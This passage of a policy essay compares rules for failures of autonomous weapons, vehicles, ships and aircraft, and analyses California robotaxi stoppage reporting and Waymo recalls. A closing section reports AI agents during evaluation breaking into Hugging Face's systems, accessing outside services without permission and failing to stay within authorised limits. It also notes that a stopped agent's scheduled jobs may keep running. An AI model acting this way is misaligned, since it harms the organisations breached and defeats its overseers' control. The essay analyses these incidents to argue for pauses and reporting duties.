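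The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses communications, it must not select new targets by itself.

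The directive requires realistic testing, including against an adversary who adapts, and senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It gives failure at least as much weight as performance. It sets no numerical limit. Much of the evidence is secret, so outsiders have to trust the reviewers.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Normal behaviour | After a failure | Proof |
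|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions | Ask the driver, then stop | Track tests, audit, and a simulated failure of at least one unit |
| EU 2022/1426 | Drive safely in ordinary and critical traffic | Stop in the safest possible place | Audit of the safety concept, tests |
| UN regulations of 2026 | Match a competent human driver | Reach a mitigated risk condition | Safety case, audit, virtual, track and road tests |
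| UK Act of 2024 | Careful and competent driving | Deal safely with a failed handover | Left to principles and regulations |
| US federal standards | Set for vehicle parts, not for automated driving | Set for some parts, such as brakes | Self-certification |
| California | Safety shown at each permit phase | Be capable of a complete stop | Test miles and a safety case |
| AC 25.1309-1B | Systems work as intended | The worse the effect, the rarer the failure | Failure analysis with supporting tests |
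| DO-178C | Software meets its requirements | Set mainly by other aviation rules | Reviews, traceability and tests |
| EASA's proposal | Learned functions perform within their domain | Monitoring and extra safeguards | Learning assurance |
| IMO code | Match a conventional ship | Enter a predefined fallback state | Risk assessment, tests and surveys |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Declared accuracy | Resilience, possibly with a fail-safe plan | Conformity assessment |
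| NIST framework | Risk within the organisation's tolerance | Fail safely beyond knowledge limits | Measures that the organisation chooses |
| Directive 3000.09 | Perform as commanders intend | End the engagement or ask an operator | Realistic tests and senior review |

### Why behaviour is easier to approve

An authority can watch normal driving from outside the vehicle. It can stage a cut-in on a track, compare the result with what a careful driver would manage, and repeat the test on a competitor's car without seeing either company's software.

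To test how a vehicle responds to failures, the approval authority needs to know what parts the vehicle has, how they depend on each other and how to imitate a fault in each. Only the developer has all of this information, and much of it is commercially sensitive. Under Regulation 157, the authority therefore receives a formal description of the system, while the manufacturer keeps its confidential analyses and opens them for inspection. The public can check how the vehicle drives but has to trust the authority's reading of the failure analysis.

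Mutual recognition extends this trust to other countries. At a UN meeting in January 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to countries that accept another country's approval. The UK's delegate replied that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. This avoids much duplicated work, but a mistake in one authority's review of a fallback could spread to every country that accepts the approval.

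The human benchmark is also of little use for failures. A careful driver who has a stroke has no fallback, so requiring a vehicle to do no worse than a person after a complete failure would require almost nothing. The comparison makes more sense for total harm, which includes the harm that failures cause, but measuring death rates takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Before approval, an authority that compares a vehicle with a human driver will therefore mostly be judging the vehicle's normal driving. Officials may think failure matters and still judge behaviour, because that is what they can measure with the access they have.

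### Prescribed fallbacks and goal-based cases

A regulator can specify the fallback or require the developer to show that the fallback it chose is safe. China's new mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, GB 44721:2026, specifies the fallback. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be capable of changing lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least stop within its lane.

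A technical service can test much of this directly by having the user ignore the request and recording where the car stops. All manufacturers must meet the same minimum, which answers Smith's complaint that a system with less equipment faces a lower standard. Firefighters and other drivers also benefit if every make of car stops in a similar way.

Any manoeuvre that a rule prescribes will sometimes be wrong. A rule to clear the lane after a collision would have required the Cruise robotaxi to pull over, as it did. Limiting braking to 4 metres per second squared lengthens the taxi's stop on a dry road from 14 metres to 24, which protects a motorcyclist behind it but endangers a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. Regulators can write exceptions, but only for situations they have thought of. Prescriptive rules also become outdated. Regulation 157 originally limited cars to 60 km/h and had them stop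 in their lane, and it had to be amended to allow 130 km/h and lane changes.

Under a goal-based rule, the developer chooses the response and argues in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, supported the draft UN regulation's focus on performance over prescription. A single goal-based rule can cover a shuttle, a lorry and a taxi, and it gives the work to the people who know the design best. The developer also cannot excuse a harmful stop by saying that the vehicle followed a prescribed manoeuvre.

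A goal-based rule is only as strict as the person who reviews the safety case. The developer selects most of the evidence, and an authority with three engineers may miss the flaw in a thousand-page argument and approve it. "No unreasonable risk" also sets no clear threshold for refusing approval.

The two approaches can be combined, and probably should be. At the same January meeting, China's delegate described the Chinese regulation as based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. An authority could likewise accept a safety case for the taxi but also pick ten faults from the developer's list on the day of the test, including the loss of a shared power supply, and require the taxi to handle all ten. Ten successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the response works at least 74% of the time, so the safety case would still have to support the claimed 99%. But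 a response that fails one time in five would have only an 11% chance of passing. The developer would have to prepare for the whole list because it could not know which faults the authority would choose.

### Where the claim holds

Approval rules do address failure. Aviation rules start from the consequences of failure, the IMO code has a separate section on fallback states, and even the old American brake standard includes a test with a disabled circuit. The UN and EU rules for autonomous road vehicles require both competent driving and a safe response when driving cannot continue.

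The rules tend to demand more proof of correct functioning than of safe failure. Regulation 157 gives a formula for avoiding a vehicle that cuts in, but it lets the authority meet the fault-injection requirement by testing a single unit. The AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy but treats a fail-safe plan as one option among several. None of the road rules in the table appears to set a minimum success rate for the fallback, although the taxi's harm rate depends on that rate as much as on how often hazardous failures occur.

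California's statute, Article 15 and the NIST framework all name a safe response but set no test for it. The IMO code requires tests but leaves the pass mark to each flag state, and the UK leaves the matter to regulations made under its Act. The gap in Article 15 is more serious than the one in the IMO code, because a flag state can agree on strict criteria with the applicant, whereas Article 15 lets a provider have no backup at all.

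Approval rules have a more general weakness with fleets, because type approval covers the design of a vehicle and not how many vehicles will need help at once. An operator could double the number of taxis per remote assistant without changing the approved design. The IMO code comes closest to addressing this, because adding a second ship to a remote centre approved for one may require a review of the original assumptions. California can restrict the size of a fleet when public safety requires it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. But this is an enforcement power, which the department would normally use only after a fleet's operation had raised a safety concern.

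## Overseeing failures in service

After a system enters service, the regulator still has to decide which failures operators must report, obtain the data, restrict or suspend the service when necessary, and check that repairs work. The reporting requirements affect all the later steps, because officials rarely act on failures that operators don't have to report.

### What operators must report

Crash reports record failures of behaviour. Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements* describes a rule requiring operators to report any collision within one day to both the state utilities commission and NHTSA. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) counted 572 autonomous vehicle crashes on the state's public dashboard for 2026, as of 19 November. Waymo vehicles were in 536, which probably reflects how much of the driverless driving Waymo does. The count doesn't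 show the distance driven or who was at fault.

A taxi that blocks a fire engine for half an hour without touching it does not appear in crash reports. In November 2024 the commission therefore adopted another measure, the stoppage event, which is a stop of at least 120 seconds when the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help, for instance from a remote assistant. It captures failures of response, including cases where the vehicle correctly detected its own uncertainty but then stayed stopped too long in a bad place.

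Waymo objects that nobody can be certain a vehicle needed the help it got unless an expert reviews each stop by hand. It adds that the 1,593 stops from the San Francisco blackout may include vehicles held up by congested merges, erratic drivers or other stationary vehicles.

The objection is reasonable about causes, but an ambulance crew stuck behind the vehicle needs it to move whatever the cause. Operators could record the cause separately. A more serious weakness is that a count of stops does not show how long they last or where they happen. If one operator has 100 stops of three minutes and another has ten stops of an hour, the first has ten times as many stops, but its vehicles stand still for half as long in total.

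A fixed threshold can also distort behaviour. A vehicle might avoid a report by creeping forward after 119 seconds, but moving is sometimes more dangerous than staying still, as it was when a Cruise robotaxi had a pedestrian underneath it. Regulators could reduce this incentive by collecting the total minutes that vehicles block a lane and exempting stops that follow a collision.

Some dangerous failures involve neither a crash nor a long stop. On 5 November 2026 three driverless Waymo vehicles entered an active construction zone on a Californian freeway. The company said its recent encounters with construction zones there had involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Operators must also report traffic citations, but a police officer has to notice the violation first. If operators had to report any entry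 into a closed lane, they would use the vehicle's own logs instead of relying on police.

### Access to the data

The commission receives stoppage data in quarterly reports, for which Waymo claims confidentiality. At a conference on 9 January 2026, officials asked how many vehicles had stalled in the blackout and when. Waymo's representative declined to answer, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later the company voluntarily disclosed the number of stops but said it was not giving up its claim to confidentiality for its quarterly reports or anywhere else.

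San Francisco's agencies still lacked data on how long each stop lasted and where it happened. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo also declined to say how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

The city wants the commission to reject confidentiality claims for stops on public roads. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, points out that ride-hailing companies have been litigating similar claims for more than a decade. It proposes that the commission presume a list of data categories to be public, to avoid repeating the dispute with every report.

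Waymo may have a legitimate interest in keeping some details of these stoppages secret, since a complete list of times and places might help a competitor work out where its vehicles are busiest or which junctions they handle badly. But anyone on the pavement can see a stopped taxi, and a fire department needs to know which streets were blocked to plan around them. At the very least, emergency planners should get the full record, even if the public gets only totals by district. With only those totals, though, independent researchers could not check the planners' conclusions.

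### What followed the San Francisco outage

The commission opened its rulemaking on robotaxi services in August 2025, four months before the blackout. In February 2026 the city asked it to make disaster planning an early priority. Each operator would have to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult the affected agencies about it and update it whenever the fleet or service area grew. The agencies could also ask the operator to test the plan, in a tabletop exercise or on the road. These exercises would apply a form of fault injection to an organisation and show whether staff answer the hotline when 30 dispatchers call at once.

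Linking plans to fleet size makes sense because queues can grow sharply. In the earlier illustration of 800 taxis sharing 30 assistants, if the fleet doubled and no assistants were added, long queues would start to form at half the rate of requests per taxi.

The city's taxi workers' alliance, SFTWA, went further and asked the commission to limit the number of vehicles, arguing that the technology cannot yet cope with disasters. A limit would contain the harm even if the plan failed, but it would also restrict a service that appears to injure fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo saw no need for new rules and pointed to its software changes, a team of incident managers on duty around the clock, and more than 100 specialists on call. The number of specialists is a poor guide to how quickly they can clear a street, which an exercise would measure.

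On 14 August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's application to expand to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that the company planned to expand gradually. The city had told the commission in February that companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending. The commission gave up some of this leverage over Waymo by approving the expansion before settling the question of emergency plans.

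*Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), the proposed decision that followed on 4 September, covers exemptions, airports, new vehicle models, the return of suspended permits and public disclosure of operational design domains. It sets no requirements for stoppages or emergency plans. The commission could vote on it on 8 October at the earliest, and the rulemaking would stay open afterwards, so the city's request could still succeed.

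California's Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed in 2026, addresses more of the city's concerns. It requires operators to tell local authorities where their vehicles are and what state they are in during a system-wide failure, and to report how quickly they respond to incidents. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* gives the law's starting date as 1 July 2028, two and a half years after the blackout.

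### Who pays when firefighters move a vehicle

When a driverless vehicle is in the way, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, according to SFMTA. If these fail, they use the vehicle's outside speaker and microphone to contact the company. If its staff cannot reposition the vehicle remotely, they can release control so that a firefighter can move it. All of this takes the firefighter away from the emergency. On the day of the blackout, the department received 801 calls, 58% more than usual.

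The city therefore bears most of the cost. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, written for an association of Californian cities that supported the bill, Conklin (2026) notes that existing law did not require companies to help at the scene. Without that requirement, operators have less incentive to hire enough retrieval crews, because they do not have to collect the vehicles that firefighters move. At the March hearing, Waymo and the city agreed that companies relied too much on first responders.

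Charging for the firefighters' time would not change much. If four of them spend 15 minutes on a vehicle, the operator owes one hour's wages, even though the delay might cause a death. The new law instead requires operators to provide local incident technicians who can help on site, and introduces local penalties for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency.

Thirty minutes is a long time at a fire. During the blackout, the first firefighters reached one burning building within four minutes of being dispatched, while a Waymo vehicle blocked another unit. An April version of the bill, analysed by the California Legislature, would have required operators to clear a drivable vehicle within five minutes of detecting the obstruction, and allowed 30 minutes only if the vehicle needed a tow or staff on site. This distinction is sensible because a working vehicle should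 not need half an hour to move aside. Firefighters should still be free to move a vehicle themselves when that is fastest, but operators should pay enough for this that relying on firefighters never saves them money.

### A flood restriction that was not enough

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into a creek. The vehicle had detected the hazard but failed to respond to it safely.

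Waymo acted the same day by restricting operation at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. On 24 April its safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 driving systems according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo owns all the vehicles and can update their software itself without bringing them into a garage, so the recall mainly creates a public record of the defect and a duty to fix it. On 12 May The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, but was still working on a permanent remedy.

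The interim measure narrowed the operational design domain. An operator can do this within hours, without waiting for engineers to write and test new software. However, it keeps vehicles out of floodwater only if somebody predicts where the water will be, and it does not correct the decision to drive in. Suppose a fleet would otherwise meet 40 floods in a season, and the restriction keeps it away from 95% of them. The vehicles would still meet two floods and respond to them as they did before.

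A month after the San Antonio incident, heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta. At least one Waymo vehicle stalled in water that reached nearly to its headlights, and another repeatedly drove through flooded streets with a journalist on board before leaving her stranded. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the company then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. Suspending service across a whole city is cruder than avoiding particular roads, but it requires only a forecast of heavy rain rather than a forecast for each street.

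By the San Francisco storm of 18 November, the problem had apparently changed from vehicles driving into the water to vehicles stopping at it. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One vehicle blocked a flooded junction, and another was disabled elsewhere.

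A vehicle that stops before deep water has avoided the defect described in the recall, but it may still cause a stoppage event. A regulator who tracked only the recall could conclude that the repair had worked. Tracking only stoppages might lead the regulator to push the operator back towards letting vehicles drive through deep water. The remaining remedy is to withdraw vehicles earlier, which would mean cancelling trips on days when the streets stay passable.

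### When to suspend, and how to check a repair

A regulator can set a threshold for intervention in advance. Suppose a fleet averages four stops a day in live traffic lanes, occurring at random. A rule that triggers a review at ten stops in a day would give a false alarm about three times a year. Raising the threshold to 12 would reduce that to about once in three years. Real stops cluster on wet or busy days, so false alarms would be more frequent. The rule would still have triggered a review early in the San Francisco outage. It is less useful for rare, dangerous failures, where a single event may justify a restriction.

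Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows how hard it is to know when to lift a restriction. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), seven Waymo vehicles drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. The company paused its freeway rides, and in June its safety board decided on a recall. It changed the software and began to return to freeways in late July. On 5 November there was another incursion, and the next day a vehicle tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

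NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the original defect: the software might wrongly prioritise avoiding other hazards, or it might fail to recognise the construction zone. An assessor should test these separately, because better cone recognition does not help a vehicle that already detects the cones but drives through anyway.

Waiting for a clean record is a slow way to check the repair. Suppose the fleet used to enter a closed zone once a month. By the 3/n rule, three months without an incursion show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is no higher than before. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 30 months without an incursion. Staged closures on a test track, with varied cones, lighting and traffic, would provide evidence much sooner. The department will lift its ban once Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. According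 to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), this means reliably detecting and responding to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, which staged tests could check.

The test also has to include the people in the system. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software that could let a vehicle set off again while a school bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), all the affected vehicles had received an update. A month later, a Waymo vehicle in Austin passed a stopped school bus because a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Testing the updated software alone would not have revealed that failure.

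Regulators also disagree with operators about who should judge a repair. Baker's proposal would let the commission's staff restore a robotaxi permit if the Department of Motor Vehicles has restored its own and the operator shows that it has resolved the problem. San Francisco wanted the commissioners to decide nearly all such cases. Zoox suggested that staff handle isolated incidents and the commissioners handle systemic risks to passengers. Zoox's division seems best, since a systemic fault can affect every vehicle at once. Baker's proposal is close to it because staff could refer cases with disputed facts or new policy questions to the commissioners.

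### Pausing AI agents

General-purpose AI agents are programs that use software tools to carry out tasks such as writing code or managing files. They have no equivalent of the roadside where a failing self-driving car can pull over, and no authority comparable to a motor vehicle department licenses them. In 2026 the main fallback was the developer's own decision to stop training a model or to withhold it.

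In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, after incidents involving its own models, it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

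These pauses resemble the suspension of a taxi service more than a vehicle's emergency stop. They prevent further exposure while people investigate, but they cannot prevent the incident that prompted them. They can also end too early. On 20 September, just over three weeks after the large run resumed, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside service without permission. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

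Withholding a model is the easiest of these measures to carry out safely, because no customer depends on it yet. Stopping an agent in use is harder. A stopped taxi may block the road, but it does no more driving, whereas jobs that a stopped agent scheduled may keep running. Stopping the agent also does not restore the files it deleted or recall the messages it sent. To reach a safe state, engineers therefore have to end the program, withdraw the agent's access, cancel its pending jobs, keep its logs and restore whatever it damaged.

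Stopping can also leave a task half done. Suppose an agent is paying 1,000 suppliers and an engineer stops it after 400. If another agent restarts the list from the beginning, those 400 suppliers get paid twice. Designers have to prepare for a safe stop before the agent starts work, for example by giving each payment a unique number so that the bank can reject duplicates.

When many agents run the same model, they may share its faults, which makes a common-cause failure likely. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. If 1,000 copies each take one action every ten seconds, and their operator needs ten minutes to notice a fault and stop them, they will take 60,000 actions in that time. A person reviewing one action a minute would need 1,000 hours to check them. Stopping only the copies that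 have raised an alarm would leave the rest running with the same fault, but stopping every copy also interrupts customers whose agents were working properly. An operator can limit both kinds of harm by capping how many copies may run before a person has reviewed a sample of their work.

### Voluntary commitments and their critics

OpenAI paused training in September and promised to resume it only when it was confident of additional safeguards. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 29 September both companies joined four others in a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

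These commitments are weak because a company can change them. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. *Semafor* reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer under commercial pressure has a reason to resume early, and it holds most of the evidence about whether resuming is safe. On 9 September, OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules.

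Other critics think the industry is already too cautious. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Their objection is strongest against a pause with no stated end, and weaker against a short pause that follows a particular incident and ends once the system passes a published test.

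Reporting is the more immediate gap. Robotaxi operators in California must report any collision within one day, however minor. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April. A duty to report such breaches promptly would let other developers check their own systems for the same fault, whether or not a regulator could also order a pause.
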